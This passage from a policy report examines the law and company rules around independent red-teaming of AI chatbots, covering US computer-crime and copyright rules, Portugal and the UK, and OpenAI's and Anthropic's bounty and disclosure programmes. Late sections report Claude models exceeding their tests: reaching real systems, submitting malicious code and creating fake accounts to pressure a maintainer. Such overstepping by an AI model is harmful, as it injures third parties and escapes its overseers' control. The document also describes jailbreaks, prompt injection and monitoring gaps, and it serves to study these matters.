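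Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how much had changed. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* treated the revision as putting the department's longstanding informal position in writing. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* found it unclear how much the department's approach to cases would change. If prosecutors had rarely pursued good-faith researchers before, the policy reduced a risk that was already small, though the researchers may not have known that.

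The policy leaves large risks in place, because defendants cannot enforce it and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) notes the remaining "possible civil liability" in its headline. A company suing under the CFAA usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but the cost of investigating an incident can count towards that sum, so a developer might reach it without any damage to its systems.

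HackerOne has pressed for the policy to cover AI research unrelated to conventional security, but there is little sign that the department has agreed. A tester who extracts another user's data from a chatbot's memory fits the department's definition fairly well, but one who measures racial bias fits it poorly.

### The AI exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Supporters of AI research made their most sustained attempt to change the law in the copyright rulemaking that ended in October 2024. It began when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a narrow exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study biases in the models and share their findings and methods, as IPWatchdog reported.

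Other supporters wanted to go further. HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) called for protection of tests for bias, discrimination and "other harmful or undesirable outputs", and asked the Office to clarify how a new exemption would overlap with the one for security research. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that includes HackerOne, gave the example of getting a system to produce synthetic child abuse material. OpenPolicy, a technology policy company, wanted the exemption to extend beyond generative AI. A group of academics that included Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, two organisers of the March 2024 open letter, joined the supporters that month.

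The exemption that researchers drafted copied the structure of the security exemption. It covered lawfully acquired devices, and computers on which the owner or operator had authorised the work. Taken literally, it would have protected a test of ChatGPT only if OpenAI had authorised it, unless an ordinary account counted as authorisation. Most chatbot testers might therefore still have had to ask first.

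The main opponents of an exemption for AI research were ACT, a trade association for app makers; Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners; and the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. None of them ran a leading chatbot. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out their objections. The disc licensors worried that manufacturers were putting AI into Blu-ray players, so the exemption could be used to break the copy protection on films. ACT and Joint Creators II thought it was too early to make rules for a young technology and wanted to leave them to legislators.

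Their most damaging objection was that the supporters had not identified a technical lock. The Hacking Policy Council and the academics pointed to account requirements, limits on how many requests a user may send, and filters that block certain prompts, but the academics offered these only as examples of what "could theoretically amount to" technical protection. The disc licensors noted that nobody was proposing to break a password and that the companies' terms of use were the obstacle for researchers. Steven Englund, appearing for Joint Creators II at a hearing in April 2024, told the Office that an exemption would not help if fear of breaching those terms was stopping projects, because the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

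Opponents also argued that researchers did not need an exemption because AI companies already ran programmes giving them access. HackerOne replied that such programmes complement an exemption but cannot replace it. The wider dispute over consent involves the same disagreement, since access programmes protect people the company has accepted and an exemption would extend protection to those it has not. I think most readers would find HackerOne's argument stronger, but the Register decided on other grounds.

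In April 2024 the Justice Department section that handles computer crime wrote to the Copyright Office that good-faith research into harmful AI outputs deserved an exemption like the one for security research. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the Register must consult in each round, also supported an exemption, but the Register's eventual recommendation differed from its advice, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

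The supporters still had to prove that researchers were abandoning work because of section 1201 in particular. The academics wrote that the risk of losing an account could dissuade researchers "by itself", and that legal risk under laws such as section 1201 made this worse. In a late joint letter, the academics and the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the number of people who had signed the open letter showed a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The signatures are decent evidence that researchers were worried but poor evidence of which risk worried them, and the academics themselves had put the loss of accounts first.

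The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to fit the evidence. She considered only generative systems, because supporters had given no examples of section 1201 obstructing research on other AI. She left out phones, televisions and disc players, because all the examples concerned services that run on the provider's computers, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. But she accepted the wider purpose of "trustworthiness research", partly because a study had tried jailbreaks on 13 kinds of forbidden request, from hate speech to financial advice, using much the same method for each.

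On this narrower request, the Register found that the researchers' use of the programs was probably not copyright infringement, which was an important point in their favor. But they lost on causation, because the harm they described came from companies' control over their own closed services, and the research probably did not involve section 1201 at all.

The statute's definitions help explain the second reason. A lock controls access to a work if a person can get access only with information or a process that the copyright owner has authorised, such as a key. Someone with a ChatGPT account already has access to the chatbot. A cleverly worded prompt changes what the model writes back, but it does not give the tester access to the program's code or any other locked work.

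Researchers could therefore treat the refusal as partly good news. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office for this clarification, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy told red-teamers that they had "cause to celebrate". HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* was more restrained, saying that the ruling reduced the legal risk but fell short of the protection requested. But a court could disagree with the Office, and the Office's reasoning would not help someone who broke a password or decrypted a model's files.

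Perlmutter called the research important as a matter of policy and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. The proceeding left chatbot testers at little risk under section 1201, but companies could still sue them for breach of contract or close their accounts.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030 and keep its condition about other people's computers. The Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027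 and replies on 22 March. Anyone who reopens the AI question will need better evidence that section 1201 stops the research, and the 2024 decision suggests such evidence may not exist.

### Portugal and the United Kingdom

Portugal has gone further than the United States by protecting security researchers in its criminal law. A December 2025 decree added an article to its cybercrime law under which certain acts of unauthorised access or interception are not punishable if the person is acting in the public interest of cybersecurity. Researchers do not have to get the owner's consent or give notice before testing.

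The duty to notify starts when the researcher finds a vulnerability. The researcher must immediately report it to the system's owner or manager, to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved, and to the national cybersecurity centre. Reporting to the centre gives a public body its own record of the flaw, so the company cannot quietly ignore the report. Researchers must do no more than they need to find the flaw, and may not seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings. They must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix.

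The article also rules out certain methods, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft, malware and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access. Some of the best-known jailbreaks rely on persuasion, and a Portuguese court might have to decide whether persuading a chatbot counts as social engineering. A more likely difficulty is that the law concerns vulnerabilities in the cybersecurity sense. A finding that a chatbot gives bad advice in 12 out of 300 conversations might not qualify, although a researcher who merely typed into an open chat window may not have committed the offence at all.

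The Portuguese rule also shows that a state can require notice without giving the company a chance to prevent the test. But it protects researchers only from punishment and does not require a company to keep their accounts open.

In British law, the legality of accessing a computer system still depends on consent. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, meaning that the person neither has the right to control access nor has consent from someone who does. The offence does not require an intention to cause damage, and the Act includes no defence for research. During the debates on what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, members of the House of Lords proposed a defence for people whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest, but the government did not accept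 it.

Ministers have since become more sympathetic. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they met certain safeguards. He did not say what the safeguards would be, so it was unclear whether a British researcher would have to tell the owner before a test, as American encryption researchers must try to do, or only after finding a flaw, as in Portugal.

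## What AI developers' rules now require

In Britain and the United States, no statute clearly protects people who test a chatbot without permission, so they depend heavily on the company's own rules. Those rules offered little protection in early 2024, when Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers and found that none protected testers comprehensively. OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading their draft, but its rules are now generous in one document and strict in another, and are hard to reconcile.

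### OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Both bans appear in a list headed "Protect people", along with bans on terrorism, weapons development and threats. An earlier version, which the software company Databricks reproduces in its documentation, already contained both bans.

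OpenAI does not define "unsolicited". Emailing the company to announce a test would probably not make the test solicited, because OpenAI would still not have asked for it. On that reading, the ban is stricter than a rule that researchers notify OpenAI before testing, and closer to a rule that they get its approval.

The policy gives researchers no obvious way to get that approval. OpenAI may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions", depending on who the partner is, what it wants to do, and what safeguards and commitments it offers. Each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. The only example the policy gives is national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI says on a separate help page that its disclosure policy explains how to "request authorization for testing", but the short disclosure policy it publishes has no such instructions and refers readers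 to the bug bounty.

OpenAI's rules require consent indirectly, through a general ban combined with several programmes in which the company invites particular kinds of testing. They do not explicitly require notice of each test.

The bug bounty is the most open of these programmes. By late 2025 OpenAI was telling testers in its rules on the platform Bugcrowd that they were "authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy". The rules override any conflicting agreement. Jailbreaks earn no reward, and OpenAI wants researchers to report them through a web form instead of Bugcrowd, but it promises a safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the rules. This looks like standing authorisation for anyone to jailbreak ChatGPT without applying or giving notice.

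OpenAI could therefore forbid a jailbreak in one document and authorise it in another. The precedence clause favours the researcher, but relying on it alone would be risky. The usage policies are newer, do not mention the bounty, and let OpenAI withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else.

The bounty rules also require researchers to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which the team "aims" to do within 90 days. A researcher could therefore start testing without permission and still need it to publish. Google's Project Zero, by contrast, sets a publication date that does not depend on the affected company's approval. It is unclear whether a bad answer from a chatbot counts as a "vulnerability" under OpenAI's rule.

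The rules combine awkwardly in the case of the self-harm study described earlier. The latest update to the usage policies, in October 2026, expressly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as nobody uses the results to train a competing model. Counting 12 bad answers in 300 is surely benchmarking, but it is also a safety test that OpenAI did not request, and it involves prompts about self-harm. If OpenAI closed the account, the researcher could appeal by arguing that the company had made a mistake, but the usage policies contain no special protection for researchers' accounts.

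In March 2026 OpenAI added a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that do not qualify as security flaws. As OpenAI (2026) explained at the launch, it covers three areas:

- harmful actions by AI agents, including cases where text planted by an attacker takes control of someone else's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time;
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning;
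- ways to defeat the company's account controls, such as evading a ban.

The usage policies would otherwise forbid some of this conduct. For example, they prohibit attempts to extract a model's protected reasoning by circumventing safeguards, while the bounty may pay someone whose prompts make the model reveal it. The most sensible reading is that a published bounty counts as an invitation, so tests within its scope are no longer unsolicited.

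Jailbreaks are outside OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The self-harm study would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because it would find a rate of bad answers rather than one fault that could be repaired.

OpenAI has dropped a requirement for advance notice before. Until November 2022, it required customers to register the applications they built on its models. It then switched to automated and manual monitoring for policy violations. That rule covered customers' products, and red-teaming raises different risks, but OpenAI evidently decided it could supervise those customers without a register.

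### Programmes that choose their testers

OpenAI also runs programmes that select their participants. It chooses and commissions outside experts for its Red Teaming Network, some of whom may contribute only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Researchers with their own ideas can apply to the separate Researcher Access Program, which covers subjects such as AI safety and misuse.

OpenAI also pays for jailbreaks, but only from people it has accepted. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first "universal" jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer five questions about dangerous biology. The prompt had to work in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those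 who are accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI will therefore pay $50,000 for an act that could get an uninvited user's account closed. The company allows jailbreaking as a method but wants to decide who does it and, on a subject as dangerous as biological weapons, who learns the result. Anyone it accepts is no longer independent in the sense used here, because the company has selected them and may pay them.

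OpenAI began a more ambitious pilot programme in November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate the safety of its AI. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Even a generous version would help only the evaluators whom OpenAI admitted.

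### Identity checks for cyber-capable models

Vetting has also spread to people who use AI models to test other companies' software. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse many requests for hacking tools, which frustrates people whose job is to defend computer systems. In April 2026 the company began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move from restricting what models can do to checking who is using them.

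OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a request to write a working attack on a published software flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refused or flagged the request from an unvetted user but wrote the attack for a vetted one. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more specialised work, also prepared the attack for a live target.

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, and OpenAI may still refuse them. Red gives approved users the specialised hacking models and is open only to organisations, apart from a few individuals with exceptions. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, went to selected Red customers on 5 November 2026, with other approved Red customers to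 follow, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic has a comparable scheme, Glasswing, which gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

Daybreak does little for a red-teamer whose target is ChatGPT itself. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply to them. A member who wanted to jailbreak an OpenAI model would still need permission from elsewhere, such as the bug bounty rules.

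Through Daybreak, OpenAI already links individual accounts to verified people and approves organisations for particular kinds of work, which shows how much checking a company can do when it wants to. But an unaffiliated expert can apply only for the lower tier, where OpenAI's Astra models keep their ordinary safeguards.

### Anthropic's separate channels

Anthropic invites outsiders to report jailbreaks but does not clearly authorise them to look for jailbreaks. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty on HackerOne and asks people to report these by email instead. Its unpaid disclosure programme, also on HackerOne, welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks too.

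In both programmes Anthropic still reserves the final decision on good faith. In the disclosure programme, it also says that it will generally presume good faith in researchers who follow the rules, which makes the clause less alarming than it sounds on its own. But if Anthropic later decided that a researcher had not acted in good faith, the researcher would have nobody else to appeal to under those terms.

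Anthropic's usage policy exempts some security research from its ban on computer attacks. The exemption covers work on systems that the researcher owns or operates, work authorised by the system's owner, and work within an authorised bounty or disclosure programme. The systems that run Claude normally belong to Anthropic or to a cloud company that hosts the model, so someone who wants to attack Anthropic's servers needs its authorisation or has to stay within its programmes. Because the exemption applies only to the section on computer attacks, it would not help someone who asks Claude for racist text to measure how often it complies.

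The result resembles disclose.io's partial safe harbor. A researcher who found a jailbreak by accident would have little to worry about, while one who planned 300 attempts would have more reason to ask permission first.

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) defines good-faith security research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Testers should do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that the flaw exists. They may not reveal it to anyone else without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

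These conditions are sensible for someone who has found a hole in a website, because one successful entry proves that the hole exists, but they fit behavioural research badly. A single bad answer would prove that Claude can give harmful advice to a supposed 13-year-old, so a researcher who then held 299 more conversations would have exceeded the minimum. But one answer doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The researcher would also be measuring a rate for publication, which may not count as looking for a "reportable vulnerability".

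Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* announced in 2024 that experienced researchers could apply by 16 August for an invitation to Anthropic's model safety bounty. Anthropic's published terms require participants, with limited exceptions, to keep the test questions, the safeguards, the models and even other participants' identities confidential. Anthropic may keep, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely. Participants might accept such terms in exchange for a reward and a clear right to test, but the terms are a poor basis for research meant to inform the public, since Anthropic controls most of what the public would learn.

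People without an invitation can still submit findings. Anthropic has a public form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Its list of voluntary commitments also gives an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems, separate from the one in its HackerOne programmes. All of these channels are for people who have already found something.

Researchers also need approval to red-team through OpenRouter, an intermediary that sells access to many companies' models through a single account. OpenRouter states this requirement more plainly than any of the OpenAI documents. It supports red-teaming "with prior approval", which lets it coordinate with the model's provider and stop the customer's account from being flagged. Customers who do not ask risk losing access to a model, a provider or the whole platform. OpenRouter also warns that some providers'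 filters inspect prompts as they arrive, so they can catch even customers who have arranged for nobody to store their prompts. Since 20 November OpenAI has required platforms that resell direct access to its models to get its approval, which gives it a say over which intermediaries researchers can use.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the wider industry

The most systematic evidence about other companies comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025). The University of Edinburgh researchers started with 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists under nine categories of AI product. To find any rules each company had on reporting flaws, they checked the standard file that websites use for security contacts, bug bounty platforms and web search results, and then the company's own site.

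The study covers 168 policies, with data up to August 2025. The researchers divided each policy into standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. For the 48 that mentioned AI flaws, they also coded what the policy covered. Two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

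The remaining 96 companies, or 36%, had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% of the 264 explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build the underlying models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel. About 40% of all companies paid for reports and 16% accepted them without paying. Most of the others with a channel offered little more than an email address.

Piao and colleagues list Google, Microsoft and Meta among nine "active supporters", which encourage reports about AI and explain what they want. Anthropic does the same. But these companies mostly treat a chatbot's answers differently from security flaws.

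Google has a dedicated channel for reporting abuse risks and accepts reports of attacks that steal a model. It generally rejects jailbreak reports, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The 2025 Stanford brief found that Google's rules for Gemini did not allow jailbreaking either. Like OpenAI, Google combined a general ban with programmes that permit particular kinds of testing.

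Microsoft publishes a separate scale for rating the severity of AI flaws, and it changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study. Its Azure rules, described earlier, let testers try to break out of an AI system's boundaries without giving notice. The rules permit this more clearly than they permit getting the system to write abuse.

Meta says it excludes some AI reports partly because they can't be reproduced, since the same prompt may work once and then fail. In early 2024 it also reserved the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers can avoid Meta's account rules by running Llama models on their own computers.

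The study classed the Chinese company Huawei as "silent", along with Intel, Samsung and 112 others whose policies had not been updated to cover AI flaws. A researcher could still report an AI flaw to a silent company, but without knowing whether it would accept the report. The study put OpenAI in a "back channel" group of companies that send AI problems somewhere other than their bug bounty. OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty seven months after the study's data ended, which would now make it harder to classify.

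The figures below are the number of times that policies mentioning a type of AI flaw accepted or excluded it.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Theft of the model ("extraction") | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden or hostile instructions ("prompt injection") | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
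| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination, meaning invented answers | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always want to hear about flaws that expose data or let someone steal a model. They are divided over harmful output, and only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking accepted it. Piao and colleagues suggest that many companies judge a report by whether it shows a breach of ordinary security. Exceptions include Skyscanner, a travel search company, which supplies an example query for people who want to test its AI for bias.

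These counts are small, and a company that declines to pay for jailbreaks may still allow them. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty rewards but promises them a safe harbor. The study is therefore better evidence of which findings companies want than of which tests they allow.

The same caution applies to the study's most encouraging figure. A safe harbor clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. This is probably partly because large, experienced companies write fuller policies and also think about AI sooner, since the policies that mentioned AI were more detailed in almost every respect. A safe harbor clause may not protect jailbreakers if the policy excludes jailbreaking. The figures also do not show whether researchers would keep their accounts, because the study treated safe harbor as protection from legal action and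 did not examine the companies' usage policies.

Some of the rules that accompany these promises are also vague. One policy strictly prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems" (large language models). A court would probably not count asking a chatbot for an offensive joke as harm, but a cautious researcher could not be sure that the company would agree, and so would have a reason to ask first.

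The policies are changing quickly, so the percentages have probably risen. In December 2018, Tripadvisor became the first company in the study to mention AI when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, at least 20 did in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of all the companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. One percentage counts incidents and the other counts companies, and the incident database relies heavily on press coverage, which favours embarrassing answers over security holes that companies repair quietly. But the mismatch is large, and it affects the researchers whose tests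 are most likely to break a usage policy. Unlike researchers who find a way into other customers' data, those who document racist answers usually cannot point to a published rule that welcomes their reports.

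## Why a developer may prefer to be asked first

AI developers publish rules about outside testing but have said little in public to defend them. OpenAI lists its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" under the heading "Protect people", which suggests a reason but doesn't explain it. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment for a January 2026 story on HackerOne's AI safe harbor, neither replied before publication. Even in the 2024 copyright proceeding, the leading chatbot developers were not among the main opponents of an exemption for AI research. The case for asking first must therefore rely on what developers have said about nearby subjects, such as biological weapons and invited evaluators, and on what the researchers' advocates concede.

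### Telling a tester from an attacker

A researcher and a criminal may send a chatbot the same words, and advance notice helps the developer tell them apart. Amazon's cloud business gave this reason in 2016 for asking customers to request authorisation, and OpenRouter gives a version of it today. Longpre and colleagues, who want researchers protected, agree that the two can look alike, and acknowledge that a company may need to review an exemption from its filters in advance, or at least after an unfair suspension.

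The problem gets worse as developers tighten their filters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the trade-off in an autumn 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic wants its filters to miss almost nothing connected with biological weapons, so they also block many harmless requests, and months of work have not fixed this. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about the restrictions and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. A red-teamer probing those filters will presumably trip them more often than a working biologist.

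Advance notice could help a developer tell researchers from malicious users. Suppose a filter flags 1,100 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to researchers and 100 to people who want the forbidden material for its own sake. Any flagged account then has about a 9% chance of being malicious. If 600 of the researchers had registered their studies, and five of the malicious users had registered under a pretext, fewer than 1% of the registered accounts would be malicious, and staff could leave most of them alone. Among the unregistered accounts, the figure would rise to 19%. Researchers who did not register would look about twice as suspicious as before, so the pressure to join an optional register grows as more researchers use it.

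Advance notice identifies an account, however, and someone else may be using it. This can happen even to a tester that developers know well, such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, the codes that let a program use a model through an account, in March 2026 and run up substantial charges on public models. If a developer had exempted that key from its filters, the thieves would have got the exemption too. Vetted-user schemes guard against impostors with identity checks and security keys, which take a researcher far more effort than an email announcing a test.

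This is still a good argument for some way of identifying testers, mainly to prevent mistaken bans. It is a weaker argument for keeping the threat of a lawsuit, since a company can find out who sent the prompts before it sues. It also gives the developer no reason to demand a veto, because knowing who the testers are is enough. However, a developer that knows could treat their accounts differently and distort the results.

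### Malicious users who claim to be researchers

A published promise of protection is open to everyone, so a person who has done something harmful might claim to have been red-teaming. Leading developers have not emphasized this worry in public. Longpre and colleagues raise it themselves so they can answer it.

They answer that a safe harbor conditional on conduct gives wrongdoers no new protection. Suppose someone gets a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, sends them to real people, and claims protection when caught. This person broke the law, harmed people and reported nothing, all contrary to the model rules, so the company can sue and close the account as it could without the safe harbor. The company's duty to prevent misuse also stays the same.

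The conditions attached to a safe harbor work well against people whose later conduct reveals bad intent. They work less well against someone who extracts dangerous instructions, keeps a copy for private use and promptly reports the jailbreak. That person has met every condition an outsider can check, and only their purpose was wrong. A company with no safe harbor could close the account without proving anything about purpose. But the company offering one does learn about the jailbreak, which someone who only wanted the instructions would have kept secret.

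"Nothing new" also describes only the final outcome. A false claim could make a lawsuit slower and more expensive even if it didn't change the result. It would cause more trouble if it kept an account open while the company investigated, but the proposed promise about accounts lets the company suspend the account first, so a wrongdoer would gain an appeal but no extra days of use.

Requiring permission does not stop people from using research as a pretext for misuse either. A malicious applicant can describe a plausible study, and a company that believes the description has then authorised the misuse in writing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safe harbors that are tied to best practices and avoid a "liability gap", meaning harm for which nobody is legally answerable. These conditions seem a better response to the worry about pretexts than individual permission, provided somebody writes down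 the best practices.

### Harm that comes before any judgement

One argument for asking first is that, for the most dangerous subjects, the developer has to decide who may test before the model produces anything, because a later court ruling on a tester's conduct can't make anyone forget information such as how to culture a pathogen.

Developers have said that people could use their models to cause harm, though they were talking about users in general. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biological work, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse the models for weapons. He also said Anthropic had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners working on defence. OpenAI acts on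 a similar view by paying for biology jailbreaks only from accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The weakness of a permission rule is that it binds only the people who ask. If a certain wording draws dangerous instructions out of a public model, anyone who finds that wording can get them. The tester adds only another copy of the text and perhaps a publication that spreads the wording. Conditions on conduct can deal with both, for instance by requiring a tester to stop at the first success, delete the text and report privately. A developer may also learn from outside testing that a filter has failed. According to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch misuse, and raised one of its estimates of chemical and biological risk as a result. Outsiders who regularly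 tested those filters might have found the gap sooner, if it was visible from an ordinary account.

The argument also applies to rather few studies. In the hypothetical self-harm study, the harmful text goes to an adult who expected it and keeps it in a private file. The same is true of most tests for racism, invented facts or bad financial advice.

Agreed tests have also caused trouble. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic knew about the work, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.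 The institute reported that in one case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer, though no harm resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude in the test instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

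Anthropic notes that running models without these safeguards is standard in such evaluations. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have switched them off, so in this respect the developer's consent made the tests more hazardous. But consent also helped with the clean-up, because Anthropic had records of the tests and could notify everyone affected.

### Duties the developer cannot waive

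A developer can give up its own right to sue, but not anyone else's. Its customers have privacy rights, publishers own the works that its models may have memorised, and the criminal law applies whatever the company promises. A cautious lawyer might therefore want to see each test plan before the company appears to approve it. Developers have not publicly given this reason for making researchers ask, so it is mostly an inference from how they behave elsewhere.

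Anthropic's dealings with METR are the clearest example. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. It still refused them customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. The first two exclusions follow from duties to other people, and the third is commercial. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

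If a company cannot waive a customer's privacy in a public promise, however, it cannot waive it in a private letter to one researcher either. The argument therefore favours prior approval over a safe harbor only in that the company's lawyers might notice a problem the researcher had missed. A published list of what is off limits lets researchers avoid most such problems. Longpre and colleagues drafted clauses that waive only the developer's own claims and forbid testers to touch other people's data, and their proposal leaves illegal content and outside systems to the law.

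A developer's duties to regulators may also give it a reason to prefer being asked first. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing to the authorities, including any that outsiders carry out, so more outside testing means more to describe.

### Tests that need the developer's help

With an ordinary account, an outsider can count how often a chatbot gives bad advice, but can't remove the safeguards to see what the model would do without them, or read the company's records of what its models have done internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. These assessments can't show the exact conditions under which a company ran its own evaluations, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

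The reason a developer has stated most fully is confidentiality. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It therefore gives chosen evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public.

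METR's work at Anthropic shows what this can achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that its models' misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed only a low risk of catastrophe. METR received the internal version, which contained material left out of the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

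Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and prompting Claude from outside would not have corrected it. This is strong evidence that some important tests need the developer's agreement.

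METR spelled out the limits of its review, which was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues said they made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but altered none of their conclusions. Still, the public learned METR's opinion of the examples without seeing the examples themselves.

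A second review covered the risk that AI could speed up its own development. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers had the private report and extensive other non-public data, far more information than for the first review. They again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

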